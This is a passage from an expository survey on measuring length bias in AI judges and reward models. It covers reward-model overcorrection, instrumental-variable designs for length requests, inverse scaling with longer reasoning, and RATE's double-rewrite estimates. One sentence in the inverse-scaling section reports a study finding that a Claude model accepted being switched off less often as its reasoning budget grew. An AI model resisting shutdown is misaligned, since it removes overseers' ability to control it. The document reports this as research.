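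Attempts to remove length bias can go too far. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on primary-school mathematics problems. For each problem, Llama 3.1 8B wrote a correct solution (171 words on average) and an incorrect one (184 words), then expanded the correct solution to an average of 477 words. A good reward model should choose the short and long correct solutions over the incorrect one equally often.

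None of the five did. The oldest, based on a model called DeBERTa, was close to guessing when the correct solution was short, but usually chose it when it was long. Several of the newer ones did the opposite and were less accurate when the correct solution was long, so a concise wrong solution could beat a long correct one. Their developers had selected the training data to discourage a preference for long answers. (If Llama introduced mistakes when it expanded the solutions, some of the lower scores would be deserved.)

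The usual check for length bias would have missed this. On RewardBench 2, a broader test, one of these newer reward models gave scores that correlated positively with length (0.27). A developer who looked only at that figure might have penalised length even more. The correlation mixes good and bad answers to easy and hard prompts, whereas the mathematics test holds the problem fixed and changes only the length of the correct solution.

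Fein and colleagues reduced both kinds of bias by editing the reward models' internal activity. They took the average difference in activity between long and short correct solutions, then removed that component whenever the models scored an answer. This largely closed the gap in accuracy between long and short correct solutions. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

A judge model can penalize padding without favoring incomplete answers. In *Judging the Judges*, the Claude model that slightly favored shorter answers still chose a complete answer over a truncated one 96% of the time.

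*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) measures a judge's length bias by subtracting its accuracy when the better answer is shorter from its accuracy when the better answer is longer. The reward model that relied heavily on length in the study by Cai and colleagues scores +87 points (96% minus 9%). A judge overcorrected to favor shorter answers has a negative score. A judge that guesses at random scores zero, so it is best to publish both accuracies as well as the difference.

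### Choosing a procedure and reporting it

The right procedure depends on what the comparison is for:

| Procedure | When it is defensible | What to publish with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adjusting afterwards | The answers already exist, and each model has many that are close to the baseline in length | Raw and adjusted scores with confidence intervals, and each model's range of lengths |
| Same limit | Users or the product have a real limit | How the limit was chosen, how often each model exceeds it with and without the request, and the win rate among answers that fit |
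| Matched references | The models should answer at their natural length | The references, the prompt that produced them, and how references of different lengths score against a common baseline |
| Reversed length order | The better answers are nearly always longer | Results before and after, the number of retries, and a control regenerated at the old length |
| Length-balanced reward model | Developers need a judge for training or for large numbers of comparisons | Accuracy when the better answer is longer and when it is shorter, and a test with long correct and short wrong answers |

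*Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) is a good example of how to report a length adjustment, because it gives scores with and without the adjustment for the same answers and judge decisions. It compares a model trained with the paper's length-control method to a wordier one trained without length control, using the adjustment built into the benchmark Arena-Hard-v2. On hard prompts, the adjusted scores were 17.3 and 16.6, and the paper notes that their confidence intervals overlap.

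Evaluators should check the judge's accuracy on their own kind of task. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) tested four AI judges on six datasets. Longer texts made the judges less accurate on three of the datasets, but not consistently on the others. A correction that works for research reports may therefore fail for stories. If two models switch ranks when the evaluation procedure changes, the evaluator should publish both rankings and explain which use each is for.

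## Testing for bias by varying the requested length

To find out what a length request does to a model's answers, a researcher has to vary the request and see what else changes. The results are easy to misread, because "the effect of length" can mean any of three quantities:

- The association between natural length and an outcome. Nobody requests a length, and the researcher checks whether the longer answers differ from the shorter ones.
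- The effect of requesting a length. The researcher puts different lengths in the prompt and compares all the answers.
- The effect of length with content held fixed. The researcher compares a short and a long answer that make the same points.

The association between length and hallucination is the easiest to measure, and it is often strong. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that answers with hallucinations tend to be longer than correct ones. *HalluCXR* (2026) tested models that interpret chest X-rays and found a rank correlation of 0.44 between length and hallucination. In the longest fifth of the answers, 97% contained a hallucination, compared with 35% in the second-shortest fifth. The shortest fifth is an exception, with a rate of 59%, because it includes many poor answers from one model that writes very little. Figures pooled across models partly reflect which models write long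 answers, so they can't be used to predict what would happen if a user asked one of those models to be brief.

Hakim presents the brief prompts as a causal test of response length, but the prompts also changed the answer format. The experiment therefore tests the prompts as a whole, and their effect may not be due to length. That effect still matters to a developer deciding whether to add a limit.

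Holding content fixed makes sense for outcomes such as a judge's score, since a judge may rate the same points higher when they take up more space. It makes no sense for the share of answers with a caveat, because caveats are part of the content and so would be held fixed too.

### Requested length as a random nudge

A researcher can choose the requested length at random, but can't set the actual length without cutting or rewriting the text. Economists often use this kind of indirect control, which they call an instrumental variable. *IV Co-Scientist* (2026) gives the two main conditions. The instrument must be correlated with the suspected cause (relevance), and it must affect the outcome only through that cause (exclusion).

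Here the instrument is the requested length, the suspected cause is the actual length, and the outcome could be whether the answer contains a caveat. Suppose a researcher randomly assigns one of two requests to each prompt. Let N₀ and N₁ be the average actual lengths under the two requests, and Y₀ and Y₁ the shares of answers with a caveat. If both conditions hold, the effect of one extra word is

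(Y₁ − Y₀) / (N₁ − N₀)

When there are more than two requested lengths, researchers use two-stage least squares. They first predict each answer's actual length from the requested length alone, then regress the outcome on the predicted length. The predicted length leaves out any variation that comes from the question or from how a particular answer developed.

Relevance is easy to check, and it sometimes fails. In Kraishan's experiment on decision biases, raising the limit hardly changed the length of GPT-5.1's reasoning. When that happens, the formula's denominator is close to zero, so the result can be almost any number.

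Exclusion is harder to check because the data may not show the other routes to the outcome. *IV Co-Scientist* gives the example of rainfall, which researchers used as an instrument for the effect of war on a country's progress. Later work cast doubt on this because rain can affect the outcome directly. *Perplexity Trap* (2025) uses the method to test whether search systems rank a document higher when its wording is more predictable. Its instrument is whether a human or a language model wrote the document, which assumes that the writer affects the ranking only through predictability. But a model that rewrites a document may also make it clearer or better organised, and a search system could rank it higher for that too.

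Length requests are especially likely to violate exclusion because they are part of the model's input, and mentioning a word count may change the response whatever the number is.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A researcher collects answers to the same prompts under three conditions:

| Request | Average actual length | Answers with a caveat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 200 words | 60% |
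| "About 200 words" | 200 words | 45% |
| "About 100 words" | 100 words | 30% |

In the middle row, asking for 200 words leaves the average length unchanged but removes 15 points, so half of the 30-point fall between the first and last rows comes from requesting a length at all. Changing the number from 200 to 100 removes the other 15 points, or 0.15 points per word. Someone who had only the first and last rows would attribute the whole fall to the 100-word difference in length and wrongly conclude that each word removed lowers the result by 0.3 points.

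The formula can't produce an estimate from the first two rows because it would divide 15 points by zero words. A change in the outcome without a change in length is about the clearest sign that the exclusion condition is violated.

A developer who adds a 100-word request to a product that had none loses the full 30 points. Relaxing the request to 200 words brings back only half of the missing caveats. To get the rest back, the developer has to remove the number or ask for caveats explicitly. In the false-premise tests by Chen and colleagues, loosening the word limit also usually helped less than removing it.

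Even the 0.15 points per word may include effects of something other than length. A request for 100 words may suggest a different kind of text from a request for 200, and a request for the natural length can't remove that difference. It is safest to describe the second 15 points as the effect of changing the number in the request from 200 to 100.

### Three ways to vary the length of reasoning

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) tested nine reasoning models for inverse scaling, where a model's accuracy falls as its written reasoning gets longer. They used three set-ups and compared requested lengths with natural variation in length on the same tasks.

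In the first set-up, the prompt set a budget, for example 1,024 or 4,096 tokens, and added a phrase such as "think harder" and the order "YOU MUST USE ALL OF YOUR THINKING TOKENS". For OpenAI's models, the researchers used the built-in low, medium and high settings. In the second set-up, the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning without mentioning length. They sampled five answers to each question, ranked them from shortest to longest, and calculated the accuracy at each rank. In the third, the prompt gave a budget of 1,024 to 16,384 tokens but told the model that it didn't need to use them all.

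One task was trivial counting with distractions. The prompt says that you have an apple and an orange, adds up to five irrelevant statements about probabilities, and asks how many fruits you have. The answer is always two. Another task consisted of logic puzzles in which the model has to work out from a list of clues who has which property. In a third, the model predicted students' grades from habits such as study time and sleep. These are some of the changes in performance as reasoning got longer:

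| Task | Models | Requested budgets | Natural variation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Counting | DeepSeek R1 | No clear trend | Fell from 70% to 30% with five distractions |
| Counting | Claude Opus 4 | Fell from nearly 100% to 85–90% | Fell by a similar amount |
| Counting | Qwen3-32B, QwQ-32B | Rose, then levelled off | Fell |
| Logic puzzles | Three Claude models, o3-mini | Rose | Fell |
| Logic puzzles | The other five | No clear trend | Fell |
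| Grades | Claude Opus 4, DeepSeek R1 | Got worse | No clear trend |

(The entries for the logic puzzles follow the study's summary table and appendix. Its main text describes DeepSeek R1 as getting worse with requested budgets too.)

For four models on the logic puzzles, the natural variation in length suggests limiting reasoning, but the results from requested budgets suggest allowing more. The requested budgets are the better guide for a user choosing a budget, because they show what happened when the budget changed.

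The results for Claude on the counting task are the most convincing evidence of inverse scaling, because accuracy fell in all three set-ups. The fall with optional budgets shows that the instruction to use every token wasn't the only cause. That instruction may have contributed to the decline in other tasks. With optional budgets rather than compulsory ones, Claude Opus 4 lost less accuracy when the distractions were Python code, and Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 declined less at predicting grades.

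In the grades task, the requested budget changed the content of the reasoning. With larger budgets, Claude Opus 4's predictions depended less on hours of study, which had a correlation of 0.73 with the real grades, and more on sleep and stress. Adding 8 or 16 examples of students with their grades to the prompt eliminated the decline for nearly all the models. Longer budgets therefore did harm by leading models to rely on weak evidence, and this could be avoided without shortening the reasoning.

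The requested budgets don't test length alone either. A prompt that combines a large number with "ultrathink" and an order in capitals may change how a model approaches a question. The study also reports that the share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers that accepted being switched off fell from 60% to 47% as the budget grew. Being told to think very hard about such a question might have this effect at any length.

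### Why natural variation misleads

Hard questions take longer to answer and produce more mistakes, so across different questions, length and error go together even if neither causes the other. Gema and colleagues avoided this by ranking answers to the same question. But answers to the same question can also differ in method. In the logic puzzles, they found that the model worked through the clues systematically in the shortest attempts, while in the longest it tested one hypothesis after another and doubted its earlier deductions. They suggest that this excessive doubt leads the model to wrong answers. An attempt may also run long because the model has already made a mistake and is trying to resolve a contradiction.

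A small calculation shows how strong this can be. Suppose that a model gets distracted in half of its attempts, at random. Distracted attempts are always wrong and always longer than the others, which are always right. The model answers each question five times, and a researcher ranks the five attempts by length:

| Rank | Shortest | Second | Third | Fourth | Longest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
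| Accuracy | 97% | 81% | 50% | 19% | 3% |

The shortest attempt is wrong only if all five are wrong, which happens once in 32 times. The longest is right only if all five are right, which is equally rare. Accuracy therefore falls by 94 points from the shortest attempt to the longest, but cutting the long attempts short wouldn't improve it, because they would still be wrong. If asking for more reasoning doesn't make distraction more likely, accuracy stays at 50% for every requested budget.

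DeepSeek R1's results on the counting task fit this pattern in a milder form, but they don't prove it. Gema and colleagues describe the correlation between requested and actual length as modest, so the requests may not have produced enough very long attempts to reveal a real effect.

Two other studies support the idea that running into trouble makes a model's reasoning longer. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) found that shorter reasoning was usually more accurate for the same question, but that the share of failed steps predicted accuracy more consistently than length did. An attempt with many abandoned steps is longer and more likely to end in a wrong answer. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) compared attempts at the same question and found that length mattered mainly for questions that a model solves some of the time. On those questions, accuracy was highest when the reasoning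 was about as long as the average correct attempt, or slightly shorter. The paper concludes that length control should focus on such questions. However, an association between length and accuracy could appear only on these questions, because accuracy doesn't vary when a model always gets a question right or always gets it wrong.

### Holding the plan fixed

Wang and Reid (2026) removed much of this problem in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* without requesting any particular length. They sampled many answers to each mathematics question from 25 models and looked for pairs that followed the same plan, with one answer at least 1.5 times as long as the other. Software hid the numbers, and then an AI judge decided whether the plans matched.

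In Qwen3-4B's unpaired answers, length correlated with accuracy at −0.25. Among pairs with the same plan, the correlation nearly disappeared. Across 13 reasoning models, the longer answer was only half a percentage point less accurate than the shorter one. Five models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output were exceptions, with the longer answer 1.9 points more accurate. When Claude Opus 4.8 judged the plans instead, the estimates for these two groups kept the same signs, but the estimate for models without reasoning training moved from +0.4 to −2.4 points, so that estimate depends on the judge.

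Two answers with the same plan can still differ in content. Wang and Reid found that the longer answers that did better contained more checking of results, while extra elaboration and restatement made no difference. So the small benefit of length in these pairs seems to come from what the extra text contains.

In *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) controlled content more tightly by using a task in which it hardly varies. They had models translate a DNA sequence letter by letter, replacing A with T, C with G and vice versa. Each letter is as easy as the last, but accuracy falls as the answer gets longer. They also corrupted or corrected letters that a model had already written, then had it continue. Earlier errors made later ones more likely, whereas errors planted in GPT-4o's biographies did not.

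Accuracy declined further with length, even among answers with equally accurate beginnings. About 95% of that decline had occurred by 67 letters. The researchers changed the letters but not the length, so this finding comes from a statistical adjustment. It suggests that length can reduce accuracy by itself, but that making a moderately long answer longer reduces it little further.

### A request that cut hallucinations

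In *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, Fujikawa and Sato (2026) found that requesting longer answers had a very large effect while they were building a hallucination detector. To get long answers for testing it, they used prompts from LongFact, a collection of questions that call for detailed factual answers. Raising the limit on output length didn't make the answers longer, so they added a sentence to each prompt asking for a detailed answer of about 180 words covering three numbered aspects, each in four to five sentences. In a second version, they asked for about 750 words and ten aspects.

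GPT-5 mini then judged whether each answer was correct. This table gives the share of answers that it marked as hallucinated:

| Model | Original prompt | 180 words, 3 aspects | 750 words, 10 aspects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 83.6% | 12.3% | 7.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.8% | 14.8% | 3.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (base model) | 92.9% | 90.4% | 91.2% |

The first two models have had training in following instructions. The third is a base model and did not follow the request. That makes it a useful comparison. If the drop had come from something common to all the runs, such as a change in how strictly GPT-5 mini judged, the base model's rate should have fallen as well. It fell by 2.5 points, compared with 71.3 for Mistral and 58.0 for the larger Llama. Subtracting the base model's change leaves drops of about 69 and 56 points. (Statisticians call this method difference-in-differences.)

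The subtraction assumes that without the new sentence, all three models would have changed by the same amount. But the base model differs from the other two in size and training, and one of those two comes from a different model family. The base model's rate also started near the maximum, so fixing a problem in a tenth of its answers may not lower the rate if those answers contain other errors. Fujikawa and Sato also gave it the start of the numbered list, which the other models didn't get. And it was affected to some degree, since its average answer grew from 190 tokens in the shorter setting to 409 in the longer one.

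The comparison also can't show whether the models benefited from the word count, the numbered aspects, the number of sentences per aspect or the word "detailed". Length alone is an unlikely explanation, because a longer answer gives a model more opportunities to make a mistake. In the factuality study that changed only the target length, from 100 to 500 words, precision fell as the target rose. Testing one prompt that asks for 180 words without any structure, and another that asks for three aspects without a word count, would help settle the question.

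Some of the drop may come from the judge, GPT-5 mini, which had no reference answers for LongFact and relied on its own knowledge. On another set of questions with human labels, it rejected 8.5% of the correct answers, typically because they were hedged or incomplete. It may rate a numbered answer that covers exactly three aspects as more complete. The base model's results can't rule this out, because the base model didn't write such answers.

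### Giving two models the same request

Varying the requested length can also show how much of the difference between two models comes from one of them writing less. Han (2026), in *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, trained a Qwen model to write in a plainer Korean style. The median answer shrank from about 1,480 characters to 152. On investment questions, the trained model also left out more of the required disclosures, such as the warning that investors can lose their money. The share it included fell by about 22 percentage points.

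Using a regression to correct for length afterwards would be unreliable here, because the two models probably gave few answers of similar length. The relationship between length and the outcome may also vary by task. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, the correlation between an answer's length and its faithfulness to the sources was −0.56 on one dataset and −0.25 on another, so a single correction would be wrong for at least one of them.

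Han instead asked both models for the same lengths. The gap shrank to between 3 and 5 points at 400 characters or more, and was undetectable at 200 or fewer. Most of the warnings were therefore missing because the new model wrote less. Because both models received the same request, any effect of requesting a length would mostly cancel out, unless the training had changed how the model reacts to such requests.

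Short answers can still include the warnings, however. After further training on answers that included them, the share of disclosures the model made rose by 60 to 82 percentage points at every requested length, and its answers were still shorter than the original model's.

The exact numbers may be unreliable because Han's two automatic detectors agreed much less often on some models' answers than on others'. Han also could not confirm afterwards that the server had used the intended model in every run.

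### The same number in different words

If a length request worked only through the number in it, rewording the request would make no difference. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, tested this with 100 short tasks and targets of 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. These are the shares of answers with exactly the right number of words, averaged over nine models:

| Instruction | Exactly right |
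| --- | --- |
| Answer using exactly N words. | 54.9% |
| Your answer should consist of a total of exactly N words. | 48.2% |
| The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N. | 36.7% |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N. | 33.8% |

Moving the number to the end of the sentence reduced compliance almost as much as phrasing the request as a prohibition. A wider target helped, but when any length from 8 to 12 words was acceptable, six models still complied less often with an instruction to avoid other lengths (81%) than with a positive instruction (89%).

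Five human annotators all agreed that "Your answer should have no length other than N words" requires exactly N words, but models complied with it 12 points less often than with the simplest version, so ambiguity isn't the main cause. The wording can also change which model ranks first. Claude Opus 4.8 was first with the simplest version but fifth with "Use no word count except N", where Claude Sonnet 4.6 was first.

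Answers can miss the target length in either direction. In a related test using the "avoid" wording from the last row of the table, 34% of answers were too short and 38% were too long. All these targets were very short, and the differences may be smaller at 200 words.

Comparing different wordings of the same length request also tests exclusion, the assumption that the request affects content only through the answer's length. Suppose that "in about 100 words" and "keep it to roughly 100 words" both produce answers of 105 words on average, with a similar spread, but 30% of the first group contain a caveat and 38% of the second. Length can't explain the eight-point difference, so the wording must affect caveats in some other way. If caveats are equally common in both groups, the test is less informative, because both wordings may remove the same caveats simply by mentioning a length.

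### The procedure

1. Randomise the request. Give every prompt each requested length several times, as well as no request at all, and run the conditions in random order with the same model version and settings. Set the output ceiling high enough that it doesn't cut answers off. Keep everything else in the prompt the same, including any instructions about structure or effort.

2. Add a request for the natural length. First collect several answers to each prompt without a request, then ask for a length drawn at random from that prompt's own answers. A single figure such as 200 words would shorten the answers to some prompts and lengthen others. Even for one prompt, if half of the natural answers have 100 words and half have 300, asking for the average produces a length that the model never chose.

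3. Vary the wording. Use at least two or three phrasings for every requested length, including the natural one, and publish them. Report the results for each phrasing before averaging them.

4. Report both lengths. For each requested length, give the average actual length and its spread. If the actual length barely changes between two requests, the experiment says little about length, though it may still reveal an effect of the request.

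5. Keep failed attempts. An answer of 160 words to a request for 100 belongs in the 100-word group. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 answers meet the target and 20% of them contain a caveat, while 45% of the other 400 do. The true share for this request is 30%. Dropping the failures would reduce it to 20% and make the request look more harmful than it is, because answers with caveats are harder to fit into the limit. Include refusals and unfinished answers too.

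6. Compare the curves. Plot the outcome against requested length, and mark the result without a request at the natural length. The vertical gap at that point is the effect of being asked at all, and the slope of the curve is the effect of changing the number. Then plot the outcome against actual length for the answers without a request. If this second curve is much steeper than the first, as for DeepSeek R1 on the counting task, the natural variation probably reflects harder questions or attempts that went wrong.

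The experiment has to be fairly large to separate these effects. In the worked example, the gap between 60% and 45% has a margin of error of about 14 points with 100 independent answers in each group, and about 6 points with 500. Ten answers to the same prompt provide less information than one answer to each of ten prompts, so researchers should treat each prompt and its answers as one unit when calculating the margin of error.

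## Testing for bias by rewriting answers longer and shorter

Randomising the requested length shows how a length request changes a model's answers, but not whether a judge or reward model favours length for its own sake, because the model writes a different answer for each request. *CAVEWOMAN* (2026) measured this for six models that don't produce written reasoning. At the mildest level of enforced brevity, 51.9% of their answers were correct but no longer matched what the same model wrote without the constraint. If a judge prefers one of two such answers, any difference between them could be the reason.

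Another way to test for length bias is to have a model rewrite an existing answer to be longer or shorter while changing nothing else. Both versions then have much the same content, so a difference in their scores should come mainly from length.

The rewriter also changes things other than length. GPT-4o corrects typos without being asked, and it may also adjust the tone or tidy the formatting. Such changes affect reward models' scores. *reWordBench* found that reward models do substantially worse when software alters their inputs without changing the meaning or which answer is better. Comparing an original with its rewritten version therefore mixes the effect of length with the effects of the rewriter's other changes.

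### One rewrite or two

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, ICML 2025) deals with this problem by rewriting answers twice. The method measures how strongly a reward model responds to any yes-or-no attribute, such as positive sentiment or, here, being long. For length, this means how much the score would change on average if an answer became long and nothing else about it changed. There are three ways to estimate this.

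The naive difference is the average score of the long answers in a dataset minus the average score of the short ones. It also includes the effect of everything besides length that differs between the two groups. If the long answers contain fewer typos, a scorer that penalizes typos will appear to favor length.

The single-rewrite difference compares each answer with a rewritten version. For a short original, it is the longer version's score minus the original's. For a long original, it is the original's score minus the shorter version's. The two versions now have similar content, but only one has been through the rewriter.

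RATE adds a second rewrite in the opposite direction and compares the two rewrites, leaving out the original. It lengthens a short answer and then shortens it again, or shortens a long answer and then lengthens it again. In both cases, the estimate is the longer rewrite's score minus the shorter rewrite's score. Both texts come from the rewriter, so both have had their typos corrected.

One of the short originals is a Reddit user's list of the advantages of SSDs, a type of computer storage. The reward model gave the original 0.1339, GPT-4o's longer version 0.1735 and the version shortened again 0.1633. The longer version scored 0.040 higher than the original (the single-rewrite difference), but only 0.010 higher than the version shortened again (the double-rewrite difference). About three quarters of the apparent benefit of length remained after GPT-4o shortened the answer again, so that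 part probably came from something else, such as tidier writing.

This table shows the results of both calculations, in thousandths of a point, for the eight samples of length rewriting that Reber and colleagues print. The last column is the score after both rewrites minus the original score.

| Subject of the answer | Original | Single-rewrite difference | Double-rewrite difference | Change after both rewrites |
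| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First-person shooter games | Short | +37.9 | +7.3 | +30.6 |
| SSDs | Short | +39.7 | +10.3 | +29.4 |
| Aluminium foil in the sun | Short | +16.8 | −8.7 | +25.5 |
| Industrialisation and communism | Short | +21.9 | +7.5 | +14.4 |
| Baseball and cricket | Long | +7.6 | −7.5 | −15.1 |
| Differences in gravity | Long | +1.7 | +5.4 | +3.7 |
| The website Digg | Long | +23.8 | −3.4 | −27.2 |
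| Nuking a hurricane | Long | +0.9 | +5.4 | +4.5 |

The single-rewrite difference is positive for all eight answers and averages 18.8, while the double-rewrite difference is positive for five and averages 2.0. The naive difference, calculated from the original answers' scores alone, is 14.1. Eight answers are far too few to draw a conclusion about the reward model, but they show how much the result can depend on the choice of estimate.

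### The two assumptions

Suppose that a rewritten answer's score is the sum of two parts. One part, A, depends on the answer's length and on everything the rewriter leaves alone, such as the topic. The other part, e, comes from the rewriter's side effects, such as corrected typos. The double-rewrite difference is then

(A_long + e_long) − (A_short + e_short) = (A_long − A_short) + (e_long − e_short)

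The first bracket on the right is the effect of length. The second averages to zero if lengthening and shortening have the same side effects on average.

Reber and colleagues' first assumption is that the side effects of a rewrite don't depend on its direction. The effects can vary from one rewrite to the next. For example, a rewriter that fixes half of all typos at random satisfies the assumption if it fixes half both when lengthening and when shortening.

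The second assumption is that the side effects add to the score independently, so that correcting a typo raises the score as much in a long answer as in a short one. This may not hold for length, since one typo in 20 words looks worse than one in 200. If it doesn't, the side effects can fail to cancel even when the rewriter makes the same corrections in both directions.

Reber and colleagues prove that, under these assumptions, the estimate is right on average and gets more precise with more answers, provided the answers are sampled independently and the scores are finite. They present the proof only as evidence that the method can work in some circumstances.

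### Typos, film reviews and real reward models

To test RATE, Reber and colleagues needed an attribute whose true effect they knew. They chose whether a film review starts with a vowel, which a reward model should ignore, and added typos only to the reviews that start with one.

One of these reviews began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr" and scored −7.6. GPT-4o changed the opening to "Great to see" so that it no longer started with a vowel, but also corrected the typos, and this version scored −5.6. The second rewrite restored "It was great", without the typos, and also scored −5.6. The single-rewrite difference, between the original and the first rewrite, suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points, while the double-rewrite difference, between the two rewrites, is zero. Over the whole dataset, the naive and single-rewrite estimates became more negative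 as the number of typos rose, and RATE's estimate stayed close to zero.

In the second test, which was about length, Reber and colleagues replaced the reward model with a sentiment classifier, a model that rates how positive a text is. Length should have almost no effect on its ratings. They selected samples of about 9,000 film reviews in which length and sentiment were increasingly correlated, until every positive review was long and every negative one short. The naive estimate of length's effect closely followed this correlation. The single-rewrite estimate stayed near zero but drifted downwards, and RATE's estimate hardly changed.

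This test is fairly easy to pass, because a sentiment classifier will usually give a review the same rating even if GPT-4o deletes or invents a fact when changing its length. A reward model may change its score in response to the same edit. The test shows that RATE can handle a misleading dataset, but gives little evidence about whether the rewriter preserves content.

Reber and colleagues then applied RATE to real reward models that had done well on a standard benchmark. The naive estimates of the effect of length were much larger than RATE's, so the researchers conclude that length bias in reward models may be mainly an artefact of naive measurement. One of the models, from the company NCSOFT, had been trained with the aim of removing an older model's length bias. By RATE's estimates, this training removed less length bias than the naive estimates suggest, and it may have taught the model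 to penalise complex answers.

Those reward models date from 2024 or earlier, but the mathematics test by Fein and colleagues found problems with length in newer ones too. That test compares two versions of the same solution, so it isn't a naive estimate, but it rewrites each solution only once. Making the long solutions short again would show how much of the effect comes from the rewriting.

### Why length is a difficult attribute to rewrite

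Reber and colleagues told GPT-4o to make each answer longer or shorter without changing anything else. This is impossible to do literally, because a rewriter has to add words to lengthen an answer and delete words to shorten it. These changes depend on the direction of the rewrite. By contrast, there is no particular reason for a rewriter to correct more typos when it adds a vowel to the start of a review than when it removes one.

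A shorter answer must drop content or say the same thing in fewer words, which changes the style. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a model rewrote solutions to competition mathematics problems as succinctly as possible. A typical solution went from about 2,100 characters to 590. Stock phrases such as "Let us consider" disappeared, and the remaining text carried nearly twice as much information per character. Denser text can also be harder to read. In 496 pairs of human texts and model rewrites, *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* (2026) found that the more the model shortened a text, the more the predicted reading time per word tended to rise.

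Shortening also loses details. *Telegraph English* (2026) compresses documents into a terse notation and tests whether a model can still answer questions about them. Of 4,081 questions about key facts, GPT-4.1 nano got 187 right from the original but wrong from the compressed version. Many of these errors involved dates, units or conditions. One document set a deadline of 30 calendar days after written notice, but the compressed version kept only "30D", which doesn't show whether these are calendar or business days.

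A rewriter that sees only the shortened text can't restore the details that were cut. In an extreme example from Reber and colleagues' tests of helpfulness, the original answer lists five hit songs, and the less helpful version is "Here are some songs from the 2000s." Asked to make this helpful again, GPT-4o wrote a friendlier introduction to a list but no list. Added material can also remain after the second rewrite. In the tests of complexity, the one-word answer "Drama" became an elaborate sentence, and the simplified version was still a full sentence about how drama explores the human experience.

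Suppose that a reward model is indifferent to length but adds 0.02 to the score for every concrete example in an answer, and that the rewriter adds one example whenever it lengthens an answer and removes one whenever it shortens it. In every pair that RATE compares, the longer text has one more example than the shorter one, whether the original was long or short. RATE therefore estimates the effect of length as 0.02 instead of zero, and more data won't correct the error.

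Whether this is an error depends on what the developer wants to measure. Reber and colleagues point out that the wording of the instruction determines which attribute the rewriter changes. RATE measures the effect of the changes GPT-4o makes when asked for a longer answer, which may include adding an example. A developer who wants to know whether padding raises the score needs a different instruction, such as "add words without adding information."

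### Errors that lean one way

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had five models rewrite scientific findings and sentences from radiology reports, and compared how certain the original and the new version sounded. Most of the models raised the certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, for example by dropping a "may". A one-sided error like this is harmless to RATE if it is equally common in lengthening and shortening, because both texts in a pair then sound too certain and the effect cancels.

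But RATE compares a text that has been rewritten once with one that has been rewritten twice, so errors that build up with each rewrite can still affect the comparison. For scientific findings, most of the change in certainty came with the first rewrite. For radiology sentences, the change kept growing, and Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of them after one rewrite and 40% after five. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) describes a similar build-up of errors in chains of translations.

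In RATE, this build-up affects short and long originals in opposite ways. The text that was rewritten twice is the shorter one if the original was short, and the longer one if the original was long. If a second rewrite always lowers the score by 0.01 points, the estimate is 0.01 too high for short originals and 0.01 too low for long ones. These errors cancel in the average if there are as many short originals as long ones. Errors that depend on the direction of the rewrite don't cancel this way.

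In Belem and colleagues' tests, telling the model to preserve the meaning made changes in certainty less common, but the remaining changes still leaned towards more certainty. Explicitly telling it to preserve certainty roughly balanced the increases and decreases, although about 40% of the rewritten findings still differed from the original. Balancing the errors helps a great deal with an average such as RATE's, but it doesn't help a patient reading one report.

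### Checking whether the errors cancel

The most direct check is to list the claims in the original, the first rewrite and the second rewrite. Reber and colleagues print one length example in full, an answer explaining why people shake their limbs after stretching. Not counting the link, it goes from 71 words to 117 and then to 56, so the second rewrite is shorter than the original. The link to a source disappears. The original says that "stretch reflex" is the name for this tendency, but the final version says that the reflex causes it.

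The scores are 0.113, 0.127 and 0.138. The single-rewrite difference is +0.013, which suggests that length raises the score, but the double-rewrite difference is −0.011, which suggests that length lowers it. The reward model may give higher scores to concise, well-written text, or 56 words may have been the best length for this question.

The two texts that the reward model scores have to make the same claims. Comparing only the original with the second rewrite can miss a difference between them. If lengthening adds an invented example and shortening removes it, the second rewrite matches the original, but the longer text that the reward model scored contains the invented example.

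It also helps to report short and long originals separately. In the table of eight samples, the short originals scored 0.025 higher on average after both rewrites, and the long originals scored 0.0085 lower. We would expect this if lengthening leaves useful additions behind and shortening leaves gaps. But it could also happen because the short originals were badly written and had more to gain from tidying. Comparing the claims before and after rewriting would help to separate these explanations.

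A third check is to repeat the whole calculation with software that counts claims, caveats or bullet points in place of the reward model. If RATE then estimates the effect of length at three claims, the longer texts contain three more claims than the shorter ones, and the reward model may have been responding to those. The software should count formatting separately, because in *Judging the Judges*, four of the five AI judges preferred text with headings and bullet points to plain prose with the same content, by margins of 40 to 76 percentage points. A rewriter that adds headings only when it lengthens an answer could easily make such a judge look biased towards length.

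A model can check the rewrites in larger samples. In *RewardExplainer* (2026), two models rate rewrites from 1 to 10 on whether they make only the intended change, both when the rewriter adds an attribute and when it removes one. A test of length should report separate averages for lengthening and shortening, because a good overall average can hide low ratings for one of them.

Some researchers discard faulty rewrites instead. *VoirDire* (Shin and Sala, 2026) rewrites texts, making some more concise, to find which AI judges react to superficial changes and give those judges less weight. It keeps only rewrites that pass automatic checks, but Shin and Sala acknowledge that it is hard to guarantee that only superficial features have changed. Discarding failed rewrites can also skew the sample towards answers that were easy to shorten.

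### Adding filler and cutting sentences

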